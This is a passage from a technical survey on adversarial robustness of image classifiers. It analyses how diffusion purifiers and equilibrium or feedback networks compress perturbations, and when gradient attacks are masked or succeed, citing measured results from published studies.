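A useful purifier cannot contract equally in every direction. If it drew all images together, it would erase the difference between a cat and a truck along with the attacker's change. To avoid this, designers rely on the manifold assumption, which is that natural images lie on or near a smooth surface (the manifold) with far fewer dimensions than the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. Almost every choice of those numbers gives meaningless static. Moving along the manifold turns one natural image into another, for example by rotating an object, while moving off it adds patterns that photographs do not contain.

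*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) cites estimates that the image manifold has about 30 dimensions for CIFAR-100 and about 45 for the much larger ImageNet. CIFAR-100 images, like those in CIFAR-10, have 3,072 pixel values. With 30 manifold dimensions out of 3,072, a random perturbation has only about a tenth of its length along the manifold, so a purifier that removed everything perpendicular to the manifold would remove nearly all random noise. An attacker's perturbation is not random, so the fraction of its length along the manifold may be different.

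### Flat manifolds

Projection replaces a point with the nearest point on the manifold. Suppose the manifold is the horizontal axis of a plane. The projection and its Jacobian are

$$P(x, y) = (x, 0), \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The projection's derivative is 1 along the manifold and 0 across it. Projecting again changes nothing, so repeating the projection does not shrink the gradient further.

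Most looping defenses approach the manifold gradually. Take the step

$$F(x, y) = (x,\ 0.5y)$$

After 20 steps, the loop has multiplied $y$ by $0.5^{20}$, about $10^{-6}$, and left $x$ unchanged. A perturbation of (0.03, 0.03) becomes about (0.03, 0.00000003). The loop also shrinks the second entry of the input gradient by the same factor and leaves the first unchanged. The spectral norm of the total Jacobian is exactly 1, however long the loop runs.

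This can give real protection. Suppose a classifier labels an image by the sign of the score $x + 10y$, and the clean image is at (1, 0), where the score is 1. An attacker who may change each coordinate by 0.2 can move to (0.8, −0.2), where the score is −1.2 and the label flips. With the 20-step loop in front of the classifier, the same attack gives a score of about 0.8 and fails. To flip the label, the attacker now has to change $x$ by about 1, five times the limit. The input gradient of the score is about (1, 0.00001), which still gives a gradient attack the right direction, so the attack would succeed if the limit were larger.

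The gradient vanishes completely only if the step also draws points on the manifold together. With $F(x, y) = (0.9x, 0.5y)$, the Jacobian entry along the manifold falls to 0.12 after 20 steps and to $7 \times 10^{-10}$ after 200. But this loop also moves every clean image toward the origin, so a purifier that behaves this way eventually destroys the content the classifier needs.

### Curved manifolds

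On a curved manifold, the derivative along the manifold is no longer always 1. Projection onto a circle of radius $R$ centered at the origin sends a point $u$ to $Ru/\|u\|$. Moving $u$ toward or away from the center does not change the result, so the radial derivative is 0. Moving $u$ sideways changes its angle, and the same sideways distance covers a larger angle closer to the center, so the tangential derivative at distance $r$ from the center is $R/r$.

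For a circle of radius 1, the factor is 0.5 at $r = 2$, 1 on the circle itself and 10 at $r = 0.1$. Moving a distance of 0.1 from (0.1, 0) to (0.1, 0.1) shifts the projected point by 0.77. At the center, every point of the circle is equally near, so the projection is undefined.

Leobacher and Steinicke (2018), in *Existence, Uniqueness and Regularity of the Projection onto Differentiable Manifolds*, give the derivative for any sufficiently smooth manifold:

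$$DP(x) = \left(I - d\,L\right)^{-1} P_T$$

$P_T$ is the projection onto the tangent space, the flat space that touches the manifold at the point nearest $x$. $d$ is the distance from $x$ to the manifold, and the shape operator $L$ measures how strongly the manifold curves toward $x$. As in the flat case, $P_T$ removes components perpendicular to the manifold. The inverse matrix stretches directions in which the manifold curves toward $x$ and shrinks those in which it curves away. For a point inside the circle, $L = 1/R$ and $d = R - r$, so the stretch factor is again $R/r$.

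A gradual loop produces the same amplification. Suppose each step moves a point halfway to the circle of radius 1. Starting at $r = 0.1$, the first step moves the point to $r = 0.55$ and multiplies sideways differences by 5.5. The second moves it to $r = 0.775$ and multiplies them by about 1.4. The product after many steps is the final radius divided by the initial one, which approaches 10, while radial differences halve at each step. After 20 steps, the loop has a singular value of about 10 in the sideways direction and about $10^{-6}$ in the radial direction.

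The manifold's reach determines how far a clean image is from such trouble. The reach is the smallest distance between the manifold and any point with two or more nearest points on it. The circle's reach is its radius. Within distance $h$ of a manifold with reach $\tau > h$, projection stretches distances by at most $\tau/(\tau - h)$, a standard bound stated in *Minimax Estimation of Distances on a Surface and Minimax Manifold Learning* (2020), which writes the reach as $r$. At a tenth of the reach, the limit is 1.11. A perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can have Euclidean length 1.74, so a reach of 3.5 would allow a factor of about 2, and a reach below 1.74 would give no bound.

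A manifold can also have a small reach because two parts of it lie close together, even if neither is curved. If the manifold consists of the two lines $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, the points (0, 0.01) and (0, −0.01) project to opposite lines, and a difference of 0.02 becomes 2. The projection's derivative in the $y$ direction is 0 at both points, so it does not reveal the jump between them.

### Denoisers as approximate projections

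A purifier uses a learned denoiser, a network trained to recover clean images from noisy ones, because it has no formula for the manifold of natural images. *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective* (2023) explains why denoising can approximate projection onto that manifold. When the noise is small compared with the manifold's reach and the manifold has few dimensions, nearly all of the noise is perpendicular to the manifold. Projection removes the perpendicular part exactly, so it nearly recovers the clean image, which is what the denoiser is also trained to recover.

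*Denoising as Projection* (2026) proves that, for points close enough to the manifold, the distance between the denoised point and the true projection is at most $C\sigma|\log\sigma|$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $C$ is a constant. This distance goes to zero with the noise, but the bound does not control derivatives, which can differ greatly even when two functions have nearly equal outputs. For example, $x + 0.001\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.001, but its derivative ranges from 0 to 2. A denoiser that approximates projection well may therefore still have a Jacobian unlike the ones calculated above.

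Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, derived the Jacobian directly. They studied the best possible denoiser for data with probability density $p$ and found that, for small noise,

$$r(x) \approx x + \sigma^2\,\nabla\log p(x), \qquad \frac{\partial r}{\partial x} \approx I + \sigma^2\,\nabla^2\log p(x)$$

The score, which is the gradient of the log-density, points toward more probable images, so the denoiser moves each image slightly in that direction. If the data follow a Gaussian distribution with variance $s^2$ along some direction, the denoiser multiplies small differences in that direction by about $1 - \sigma^2/s^2$. With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the factor is 0.99 for a variance of 1 and 0.9 for a variance of 0.1. Repeating the step 20 times leaves 82% of a difference in the first case and 12% in the second.

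Between two clusters of data, the log-density can curve upward, which makes the factor exceed 1. Suppose a clean value is −1 or 1 with equal probability and the noise has standard deviation 0.5. The best denoiser is then $\tanh(4x)$. Its slope is about 0.005 at $x = 1$ and 4 at $x = 0$, where the two clean values are equally likely. Much like projection onto the circle, it strongly shrinks small input changes near typical data and amplifies them where the clean value is ambiguous.

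Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, use the general form of this result. For an ideal denoiser, the Jacobian is a multiple of the posterior covariance, which describes how much the possible clean images vary once the noisy image is known. They compared three ImageNet models of increasing quality on 100 images at each noise level. The better generators had larger top eigenvalues, especially in the early and middle denoising steps, even though the three models had almost indistinguishable denoising errors. This suggests that a better generative model need not suppress every direction more strongly. However, each Jacobian was for a single denoising prediction, calculated in a compressed representation, and not for a complete purifier.

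*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) describes denoising as shrinkage along axes that depend on the image, and shows that when the denoising error is small, most of the shrinkage factors are close to zero. In an example from *Classification-Denoising Networks* (2024), the denoiser amplified the directions with the largest eigenvalues, which contained large-scale features of the image, and discarded those with the smallest, which looked like shapeless noise.

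### Why training makes maps contract

Denoisers belong to a broader family of networks called autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input. An encoder turns the image into a set of features, and a decoder turns the features back into an image. Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, trained autoencoders with an explicit penalty on the encoder's derivatives:

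$$\sum_x \left( \text{reconstruction error}(x) + \lambda\,\|J_f(x)\|_F^2 \right)$$

The squared Frobenius norm $\|J_f\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of the encoder's Jacobian. Penalizing this norm alone would make the features constant. The reconstruction term prevents this because the network must distinguish neighboring training images to reproduce them. Together, the two terms keep the features sensitive along the directions in which the data vary and remove sensitivity in other directions.

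The measured singular values agreed with this account. The penalized encoder had fewer large singular values than ordinary autoencoders, and the rest fell off more sharply. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the penalty reduced the average Jacobian norm from 0.00175 to 0.000073. Starting classifier training from these features reduced the error rate from 1.78% to 1.14%. Stacking a second such encoder on the first increased the contraction.

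About 86% of the penalized encoder's units were saturated on MNIST, with slopes close to zero. Rifai and colleagues also took random points at increasing distances from an image and compared those distances before and after encoding. Contraction was strongest close to the image and at first weakened farther out. The Jacobian at an image can therefore overstate how much the encoder shrinks a larger perturbation.

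Denoising training has a similar effect without an explicit penalty. Alain and Bengio showed that for small noise, the denoising loss is approximately the ordinary reconstruction error plus $\sigma^2$ times the squared Frobenius norm of the whole autoencoder's Jacobian. *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (Fumero, Moschella and colleagues, 2025) lists other causes of contraction in ordinary training, including common weight initializations, penalties on large weights, and a narrow layer between encoder and decoder.

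### When training images become attractors

Contraction can be strong enough to make each training image a fixed point that attracts nearby images. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, trained a large autoencoder on 500 ImageNet images, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, until the error was below $10^{-8}$. At every training image, all eigenvalues of the Jacobian were below 1 in absolute value. Repeatedly applying the network to a training image with part covered or replaced usually restored the original. Some corrupted images instead converged to a different but similar-looking training image, because the corruption had moved them into its basin of attraction.

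They then started the loop from 40,000 test images and 20,000 images of random noise, and found no attractors other than the training images. If this holds generally for that network, the loop can end only at one of the 500 training images. It would then erase all differences within each basin, including differences along the manifold, and its gradient would approach zero as the number of steps grows. This may not be visible after a single pass. In a similar network trained on MNIST, a test digit could look almost unchanged after one pass but turn into a training digit after repeated passes.

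Fitting the training data does not by itself create attractors. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved that some networks reproduce a training image exactly but push nearby images away from it. For a network with one hidden layer, a particular kind of starting weights, and a single training image, they derived the largest eigenvalue at that image. It was 0.263 in a worked example with two hidden units, so 20 repetitions would shrink a small difference by a factor of about $4 \times 10^{11}$. In experiments on 100 MNIST images, a network with one hidden layer of 512 units stored none as attractors, while a network of the same width with 31 layers stored 99.

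Jiang and Pehlevan (2020), in *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders*, extended the theory to many training images in the limit of infinitely wide networks. They found that the largest eigenvalue drops below 1 as the length of the input vectors grows. Whether training images become attractors can therefore depend on how the data are scaled.

Fumero and colleagues repeatedly decoded and re-encoded the features of 30 autoencoders, which had between 2 and 512 features each. Those with 2 to 16 features reconstructed new images poorly, and their attractors resembled individual training images. Wider autoencoders reconstructed new images better, and their attractors resembled training images less. In a network trained on MNIST, the loop had one attractor at the start of training and gained more as the network learned. The number and placement of attractors determine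 how much content survives a loop that runs to convergence. Practical purifiers usually stop after a fixed number of steps, so they may preserve differences that a longer run would erase.

### Compression in diffusion purifiers

Liu and Wei's main CIFAR-10 experiments on diffusion purifiers used DDPM, a standard diffusion model that adds noise over 100 steps and removes it over another 100, adding fresh noise at each denoising step. They compared it with DDIM, whose denoising steps add no noise, and with a reverse-only version that skips the initial noising. A standard classifier then labeled the purified images. Without a purifier, its accuracy on the 1,000 test images was 94.8%.

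Liu and Wei found that purification moves images with small perturbations farther from the clean image, whereas "Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification", which introduced DiffPure, had suggested that it recovers the clean image. PGD attacks at 8/255 moved images by an average Euclidean distance of 1.08, but after DDPM purification they were 3.64 from the clean image. With DDIM, the distance rose to 2.81. The distance also rose for random perturbations of the same size. Only much larger random perturbations shrank. For example, purification reduced one of length 16 to 9.3.

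Most of this movement comes from the purifier's noise. Liu and Wei made many randomly perturbed copies of an image and measured the copies' average distance from their center. It was 1.004 before purification. After purification, it was 3.282 when the purifier drew new noise for each copy and 0.241 when it used the same noise for all of them. The purifier's noise caused about 170 times as much variance in the output as the perturbations did.

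For a fixed draw of noise, purification thus moves the whole neighborhood and packs it about four times as tightly. The neighborhood is now centered on the purified version of the clean image. The classifier has to recognize this version instead of the original, which lowers clean accuracy to about 86%.

Compression by a factor of four over 200 steps is a reduction of about 0.7% per step. A loss gradient pointing in a random direction would shrink by about the same factor on its way back through the loop, so it would be far from vanishing and still large enough for ordinary computer arithmetic to handle.

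### Where the compression comes from

To explain the effect, Liu and Wei analyze a simple loop that follows the score of a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - h\,\Sigma^{-1}(x_t - \mu)$$

Along a direction with variance $\sigma_i^2$, each step multiplies differences by

$$1 - \frac{h}{\sigma_i^2}$$

This factor follows from Alain and Bengio's formula, with the step size $h$ in place of the noise variance. Images vary a lot along the manifold and very little across it, so the loop mostly shrinks differences across it. If $h$ is more than twice the images' variance in some direction, the loop overshoots and differences in that direction grow.

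Adding noise in the diffusion model shrinks the image and any perturbation by only about 10% in total. The rest of the shrinkage happens during denoising, where the learned score field converges, meaning that its arrows point inward on average. Liu and Wei found that random perturbations first shrank during denoising at the rate expected perpendicular to the manifold. The shrinkage then slowed toward the much weaker rate along the manifold, because what remained of each perturbation lay increasingly along it. The measurements departed from the Gaussian prediction in the later steps, so the formula explains the pattern better than it predicts the exact values.

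### Robust accuracy with the noise fixed

Liu and Wei used the same noise during the attack and the test, so that the attacker's draw matched the defense's. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy against PGD with full gradients fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. On ImageNet, robust accuracy against BPDA at 4/255 fell from 63.7% to 29.5%.

Averaging gradients over 15 draws with EOT closed only part of the gap on CIFAR-10, leaving 59.3% robust accuracy. The EOT perturbations had an average correlation of only 0.17 with those from the fixed-noise attack. Two perturbations calculated for different fixed draws had a correlation of 0.08, and an attack made for one draw left 77.4% accuracy on another.

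Liu and Wei explain these results with a geometric model in which a perturbation succeeds if its component along a particular adversarial direction exceeds a threshold, so the successful directions form a cap on a high-dimensional sphere. To test the model, they took the classifier without a purifier and turned perturbations of constant length from random directions toward an adversarial one. Accuracy usually dropped sharply over a narrow range, which supported the model. Under the model, an attack poorly aligned with the fixed-noise attack should miss the cap. Among the attacks they tried, better alignment went with lower robust accuracy, but none of those that lacked the test noise had a correlation above 0.2.

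They regard the fixed-noise figure as the genuine robustness and the remainder as gradient masking caused by randomness. That is debatable, because if an attacker really cannot predict the noise, a perturbation has to work for many draws, which is harder than fooling a single known one. Some of the difference between 23.7% and 59.3% may be real protection. But 59.3% probably overestimates robustness to unpredictable noise, since the stronger attack by Du and colleagues brought a similar defense below 50%. The fixed-noise test is better for studying contraction because it evaluates a single deterministic map. Its result is still an upper bound from one gradient attack with 40 steps, and Liu and Wei cite a concurrent evaluation with controlled noise that found 16.8%.

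### Predicting robustness from compression

Liu and Wei define the compression rate as the length of a perturbation after purification divided by its length before, with the noise fixed. They average it over random perturbations, which requires no gradients. For DDPM the average was 0.230 for perturbations of up to 2/255 per pixel, 0.239 at 16/255 and 0.268 at 32/255. The purifier is therefore close to linear for random perturbations of the size used in attacks.

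They then predicted robust accuracy from this average. For each test image, they searched for the smallest attack that fools the classifier alone. If purification shrinks an 8/255 attack to 0.231 of its size, the classifier faces the equivalent of about 1.85/255. The predicted robust accuracy is the share of images that need a larger attack than that. The predictions below use the classifier's smallest perturbations around the purified clean images.

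| Purifier, 100 denoising steps | Average compression rate | Predicted robust accuracy | Measured with fixed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-only | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| DDPM | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| DDIM | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

Small differences in compression matter because the smallest successful attack on many images is around 2/255. The relationship between compression and robust accuracy also held when the number of steps changed. DDPM with 150 denoising steps had a compression rate of 0.201 and 35.3% robust accuracy, almost the same as the reverse-only version with 100 steps. With 10 steps, DDPM had a compression rate of 0.552 and 0.1% robust accuracy. Distance to the clean image and similarity between the distributions of purified and clean images predicted robustness much less consistently than compression rate did.

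This is good evidence that compression produces part of the measured robustness. If the attacks had failed only because of bad gradients, the results would be unlikely to match the classifier's own smallest perturbations. The evidence is weaker on ImageNet, where the method predicts 42.2% for DDPM, but the fixed-noise attack on a purifier left only 29.5%, even though it used approximate gradients. The two experiments report different clean accuracies, 73.6% and 68.5%, so their settings may not match exactly.

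### Random directions and chosen directions

The compression rate in these predictions is an average over random directions, so it can understate how much of a perturbation survives when an attacker chooses the direction. In a Gaussian example with 3,072 dimensions, 40 lie along the manifold with variance 1 and the rest lie across it with variance 0.01. With a step size of 0.001, each step multiplies differences by 0.999 along the manifold and 0.9 across it. After 100 steps, the factors are 0.90 and 0.00003. A random perturbation keeps about 10% of its length, nearly all of it along the manifold. One that starts along the manifold keeps 90%, almost nine times as much.

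For real purifiers, the average compression rate only loosely limits how much a perturbation can grow in the worst direction. In high dimensions, this rate is close to the root mean square of the total Jacobian's singular values. A rate of 0.231 in 3,072 dimensions therefore means that the squared singular values add up to about 164. The sum would be the same if every direction shrank to 0.231 of its length or if 164 directions passed unchanged and all others disappeared. In principle, a single direction could even grow by a factor of 12.8.

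The predicted robust accuracy was too high for the reverse-only version and for DDPM, though not for DDIM. Such overestimates would be expected if attackers find weakly compressed directions, and Liu and Wei acknowledge that compression differs between directions. They also point out that the predicted accuracy changes steeply near a compression rate of 0.2, so a small error in the rate could also cause the overestimates. Measuring the compression rate along successful attacks would help separate these explanations.

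The average works well, which suggests that the classifier's weak directions lie mostly across the manifold, where the purifier compresses. The earlier classifier with score $x + 10y$ is an example. Without a purifier, changing both coordinates by up to $\varepsilon$ can change its score by $11\varepsilon$. If the purifier shrinks $y$ to 0.23 of its size and leaves $x$ alone, the largest change is $3.3\varepsilon$, or 30% of the original. This is close to the 23% that compression across the manifold alone would suggest. As that compression becomes stronger, the largest change approaches $\varepsilon$, about 9% of the original, and further steps cannot reduce it below that. To do better, the classifier would have to become less sensitive along the manifold, or the purifier would have to erase some of the differences between natural images.

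## Why gradients need not vanish when the input enters at every step

Contraction erases the influence of a loop's starting state, but an input-injected loop receives the image again at every step. The image therefore still influences the label, and an attacker usually has a gradient to follow.

### The gradient at a fixed point

Suppose the loop has settled at a fixed point $h^* = F(h^*, x)$. A small change in the image affects the right-hand side directly, because $F$ depends on $x$, and indirectly, because the fixed point moves. Let $J_x$ and $J_h$ be the Jacobians of $F$ with respect to the image and the state, both at the fixed point. Differentiating both sides gives

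$$\frac{dh^*}{dx} = J_h\,\frac{dh^*}{dx} + J_x$$

and solving for the derivative gives

$$\frac{dh^*}{dx} = (I - J_h)^{-1}J_x, \qquad \nabla_x L = J_x^{\top}\,(I - J_h^{\top})^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(h^*)$$

This method is implicit differentiation. It needs only the fixed point itself, so, as Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021), in *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization*, point out, it works no matter how the solver got there. The inverse exists unless $J_h$ has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. If the spectral radius of $J_h$ is below 1, the derivative is also a sum:

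$$(I - J_h)^{-1}J_x = J_x + J_hJ_x + J_h^2J_x + J_h^3J_x + \cdots$$

The first term is the effect of the image's most recent entry into the loop, which is not multiplied by any state Jacobian. The second is the effect of the entry one step earlier, which is multiplied by one, and so on. In a start-only loop, the image enters once, so its gradient is a single product that contains the state Jacobian of every step.

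In the loop $h_{k+1} = 0.5h_k + 0.5x$, starting from zero with $x = 1$, the states are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, approaching 1. After 20 steps, the derivative of the state with respect to $x$ is $1 - 0.5^{20}$, about 0.999999. The derivative with respect to the starting state is $0.5^{20}$, about 0.000001. A change in $x$ therefore reaches the final state almost unchanged, even though the effect of the starting state has nearly disappeared.

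If the loop is a contraction in the Euclidean norm, the inverse matrix cannot shrink the gradient by more than half. Let $u = (I - J_h^{\top})^{-1}\nabla\ell$, so that $\nabla\ell = u - J_h^{\top}u$. If $J_h$ has spectral norm $L_h < 1$, then $\nabla\ell$ is at most $1 + L_h$ times as long as $u$, so $u$ is more than half as long as $\nabla\ell$. If the input gradient of such a model is tiny at its fixed point, the cause must be $J_x$ or the readout. For example, saturated units can make $J_x$ small, as they can in an ordinary network.

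### How far an attacker can move the fixed point

Suppose that $F$ brings any two states closer by a factor of at least $L_h < 1$, and that changing the image by $\delta$ changes the output of $F$ by at most $L_x\|\delta\|$. Let $h^*$ and $h'$ be the fixed points for the clean and the altered image. Then

$$\|h' - h^*\| = \|F(h', x+\delta) - F(h^*, x)\| \le L_h\|h' - h^*\| + L_x\|\delta\|$$

and therefore

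$$\|h' - h^*\| \le \frac{L_x}{1 - L_h}\,\|\delta\|$$

With $L_h = 0.99$ and $L_x = 0.5$, the bound allows the loop to amplify a perturbation 50-fold. The loop $h_{k+1} = 0.99h_k + 0.5x$ reaches this limit. Each step keeps 99% of what has already accumulated and adds half of the attacker's change. The amplification is 9 after 20 steps, 32 after 100 and almost 50 after 500, so running the loop longer makes it more sensitive. If $x$ is a single pixel value, a change of 8/255 eventually moves the state by about 1.6.

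Stronger contraction lowers the bound, but only to $L_x$, the sensitivity of a single step. Contraction guarantees that the iteration settles to the same state wherever it starts. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) explains that contraction is a natural way to show that an equilibrium network has a solution. *Expressive Power of Implicit Models* (2025) uses separate constants for contraction in the state and sensitivity to the input.

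Some contracting loops have no single limit on how much they amplify changes in the input. *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) and *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) propose networks in which the input also sets the loop's weights. These networks contract for every input, but the guarantee on their sensitivity to the input is only local. A one-dimensional example is $F(h, x) = 0.5\sin(x)\,h + x$, which at least halves the distance between states for every $x$. Its fixed point is $x/(1 - 0.5\sin x)$, whose derivative is 1 at $x = 0$ but about 32 at $x = 20\pi$.

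### Penalizing the state Jacobian

As training proceeds, equilibrium models need more and more evaluations of $F$ to reach the same tolerance, sometimes over three times as many by the end. To make the models settle faster, Bai and colleagues added the squared Frobenius norm of $J_h$ to the training loss, estimating it by multiplying $J_h$ by a random vector. On CIFAR-10, their penalized model needed 6 evaluations instead of 17, and its accuracy was 93.1% instead of 93.6%.

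The penalty does not include $J_x$, so the model can contract more strongly and still respond just as much to its input. The loops $0.5h + 0.5x$ and $0.1h + 0.9x$ both have the fixed point $h^* = x$, whose derivative with respect to $x$ is 1. Bai and colleagues saw this in a 200-parameter model trained to fit a curve. The model learned almost the same function from input to equilibrium with penalty weights of 0, 2 and 4, but the penalty made the step function much flatter in the direction of the state. The target curve has a slope of −3 at $x = 0$, and a model that fits it closely has to reproduce roughly that slope however fast its loop settles.

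Bai and colleagues did not force the spectral radius below 1, because such a strong restriction could limit what the model can represent. A fixed point can exist without contraction. The loop $h_{k+1} = -2h_k + 3x$ has the fixed point $h^* = x$, but repeating the update moves $h_k$ away from it, and the series for the derivative diverges. A solver such as Newton's method can still find the fixed point, and the implicit formula gives the correct derivative, $3/(1+2) = 1$.

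*Joint inference and input optimization in equilibrium networks* (2021) applies the penalty at a randomly chosen state along the solver's path. The solver sometimes takes more than 80 iterations, and penalizing only the last state would leave the earlier ones unstable.

### Feedback and predictive coding networks

CNN-F is a start-only loop, but on CIFAR-10 its two iterations change the features too little for the gradient to vanish. Each update keeps 90% of the current features and adds 10% of the regenerated ones. Even if the regenerated features did not respond to the current ones, 81% of a difference in the starting features would remain after two iterations.

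CNN-F's activation functions are a more likely source of trouble. A unit with input $f$ outputs $\max(f, 0)$ where the feedback signal is positive and $\max(-f, 0)$ where it is negative. With $f = 2$, the output jumps from 2 to 0 when the feedback turns negative, and other changes in the feedback have no effect on it. Huang and colleagues therefore had to approximate the derivative.

They also varied how much of the network lay inside the loop. The end-to-end attack trailed the score-averaging version by 6 points with five blocks of layers before the loop, 17 points with four, and 22 with three, always with two iterations. Moving blocks into the loop adds more of these activation functions to the end-to-end calculation, which fits the explanation that the approximation misleads the attack. It also makes the calculation deeper, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of the approximation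 from the effect of depth.

Repetition can also mask gradients in other defenses where the input enters only at the start. *Keep It Real* (2025) found that repeatedly applying a compression defense mainly masks gradients, and that the best attack approximated the gradient with fewer repetitions than the defense used.

Predictive coding is a theory from neuroscience in which each layer of a network predicts the activity of another, and the network adjusts its state to reduce its prediction errors. The algorithm in *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning* (2025) fixes the lowest layer to the input before the loop begins and gives the other layers small random starting values. The input therefore enters at every step, and contraction removes only the effect of the random starting values.

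In some of these networks, predictions run from the image toward the label. *Faster Predictive Coding Networks via Better Initialization* (2026) describes their inference as a dynamical system over the layers' states, which typically runs for about five steps per layer. During training, the image and the correct label are fixed. At test time the label is free, and every prediction error can fall to zero if each layer takes the value that the layer below predicts. These are the values an ordinary forward pass computes, as *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2025) explains. Once settled, such a network has the same input gradient and adversarial examples as an ordinary network with the same weights.

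Predify is different because its feedback remains active at test time. Its default update gives a weight of 0.8 to the signal from below, 0.1 to the prediction from above, and 0.1 to the layer's previous state. Without the prediction and the error correction, a layer would settle at 0.8/0.9, or 89%, of its ordinary response. Its derivative would also fall to 89% of its ordinary value, so it would not vanish.

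Choksi and colleagues tried to make Predify assign a particular wrong label to each of 1,000 ImageNet images that it had classified correctly at every time step. On average, the attacks succeeded less often at later time steps, though there were reversals at some perturbation sizes. They also tested HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only predicted labels, on 100 images and one of the two networks. Since HopSkipJump needs no gradient from the model, gradient masking alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. They nonetheless describe the networks as far less robust than the best defenses.

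### Separate forward and backward solves

The implicit gradient also has a practical weakness. The matrix $J_h$ is enormous (for one ImageNet model its side length is about 198,000 per image), so programs do not invert $I - J_h$. They find $u$ by solving a second fixed-point equation:

$$u = J_h^{\top}u + \nabla\ell(h^*)$$

Multiplying the solution by $J_x^{\top}$ gives the input gradient. A program that starts from $u = 0$ and repeats this update adds one term of the series each time. Seven repetitions give 99% of the solution when $J_h = 0.5$, but only 7% when $J_h = 0.99$.

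The forward solver returns the state that determines the label, and the backward solve uses only that state. If the state is not a fixed point, the implicit formula describes a different function from the one the model computes. Suppose the loop $h_{k+1} = -2h_k + 3x$ starts from zero and stops after eight steps. The result is $-255x$, so the true derivative is −255, but the implicit formula gives 1. An attack that follows this gradient moves $x$ in the wrong direction, even though the gradient is neither small nor affected by rounding.

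Yang and colleagues found this kind of failure in equilibrium models they had trained on adversarial examples from CIFAR-10 at 8/255. One model used 8 forward and 7 backward iterations. Its forward solver did not converge, since one more application of $F$ changed the state by more than 75% of the new state's length. The model classified 78.24% of unattacked images correctly.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
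|---|---|
| PGD with the implicit gradient, 10 steps | 79.97% |
| PGD with the implicit gradient, 1,000 steps | 80.10% |
| PGD with an unrolled gradient, 10 steps | 37.07% |
| PGD with an unrolled gradient, 1,000 steps | 36.39% |
| Square Attack | 5.95% |

Following the implicit gradient made the images slightly easier to classify, and using a hundred times as many steps did not help. Applying $F$ a few more times to the final state and differentiating through those steps gives the unrolled gradient, which led to a much better attack. However, the gradient-free Square Attack showed that almost all of the apparent robustness was false.

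Contraction cannot explain this result. Yang and colleagues trained a similar model with eight times the usual Jacobian penalty and tracked the spectral radius of $J_h$. The spectral radius rose far above 1 later in training, so the loop was not contracting in any norm at those states. Around the same time, the model's accuracy under the standard attack exceeded 60%. They also trained a model with unrolled gradients, which came much closer to equilibrium, with a remaining error of about 4%, and its spectral radius stayed below or around 1.

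More solver iterations also fixed the problem. With 18 forward and 20 backward iterations, the model reached equilibrium, and the gradients became good enough for PGD to beat Square Attack, which uses no gradients. PGD left 39.92% accuracy with the implicit gradient and 40.00% with the unrolled one, while Square Attack left 47.20%.

### Attacks on intermediate states

Reaching equilibrium did not remove all masking. Yang and colleagues noticed that a model could appear more robust when they took the label from an earlier state of the forward solver instead of the last one. With 50 forward and 50 backward iterations, accuracy under standard PGD attacks was about 37% at the final state but about 74% at the best earlier state. The higher figure is misleading because the backward solve starts from the final state and bypasses the earlier ones, so the attack targeted a different output from the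 one used for the label.

One way to account for the forward path in the gradient is to run the backward calculation alongside the forward solver and reuse the solver's estimate of the inverse Jacobian. Another is to start from an intermediate state, apply $F$ a few times and differentiate through those applications. When aimed at intermediate states, the first method reduced the 74% to 12.44%.

Yang and colleagues also tried averaging all the intermediate states before the readout. This raised the robust accuracy of the 10-million-parameter model trained with unrolled gradients from 42.67% to 47.12% under their strongest PGD attack. They compared the averaging versions with ordinary adversarially trained networks of similar size.

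| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium model | 10 million | 79.67% | 47.12% | 48.37% |
| ResNet-18 | 10 million | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Equilibrium model | 48 million | 81.17% | 51.70% | 54.09% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 48 million | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Yang and colleagues describe the equilibrium models as competitive or slightly more robust, which holds for the larger model under AutoAttack. But AutoAttack, which is normally stronger than 10-step PGD, was weaker against both equilibrium models. They suggest that it overfits to the gradients they supplied, which are approximations. Each network's lowest accuracy under attack is a better guide, and by that measure both equilibrium models are slightly less robust than the ordinary networks. They are also less accurate on clean images.

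The clearest evidence about the loop itself comes from a model without adversarial training. Yang and colleagues used the training recipe of Bai and colleagues, which includes the Jacobian penalty, and the model reached 92.53% clean accuracy. A standard 10-step PGD attack reduced its accuracy to 0%, so the gradient had evidently not vanished, and settling toward an equilibrium had not protected the model.

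*How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) also concludes that deep equilibrium models are not robust on their own, and warns that several earlier evaluations used inexact gradients. Some models with restricted weights do have robustness certificates, and *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) lists several.

### A loop between image and text

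*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent input-injected defense built on CLIP, a model that labels an image by comparing its features with those of a short text for each class. The defense uses the text features to guide how CLIP encodes the image, then uses the image features to adjust the text. Each pass encodes the same image again.

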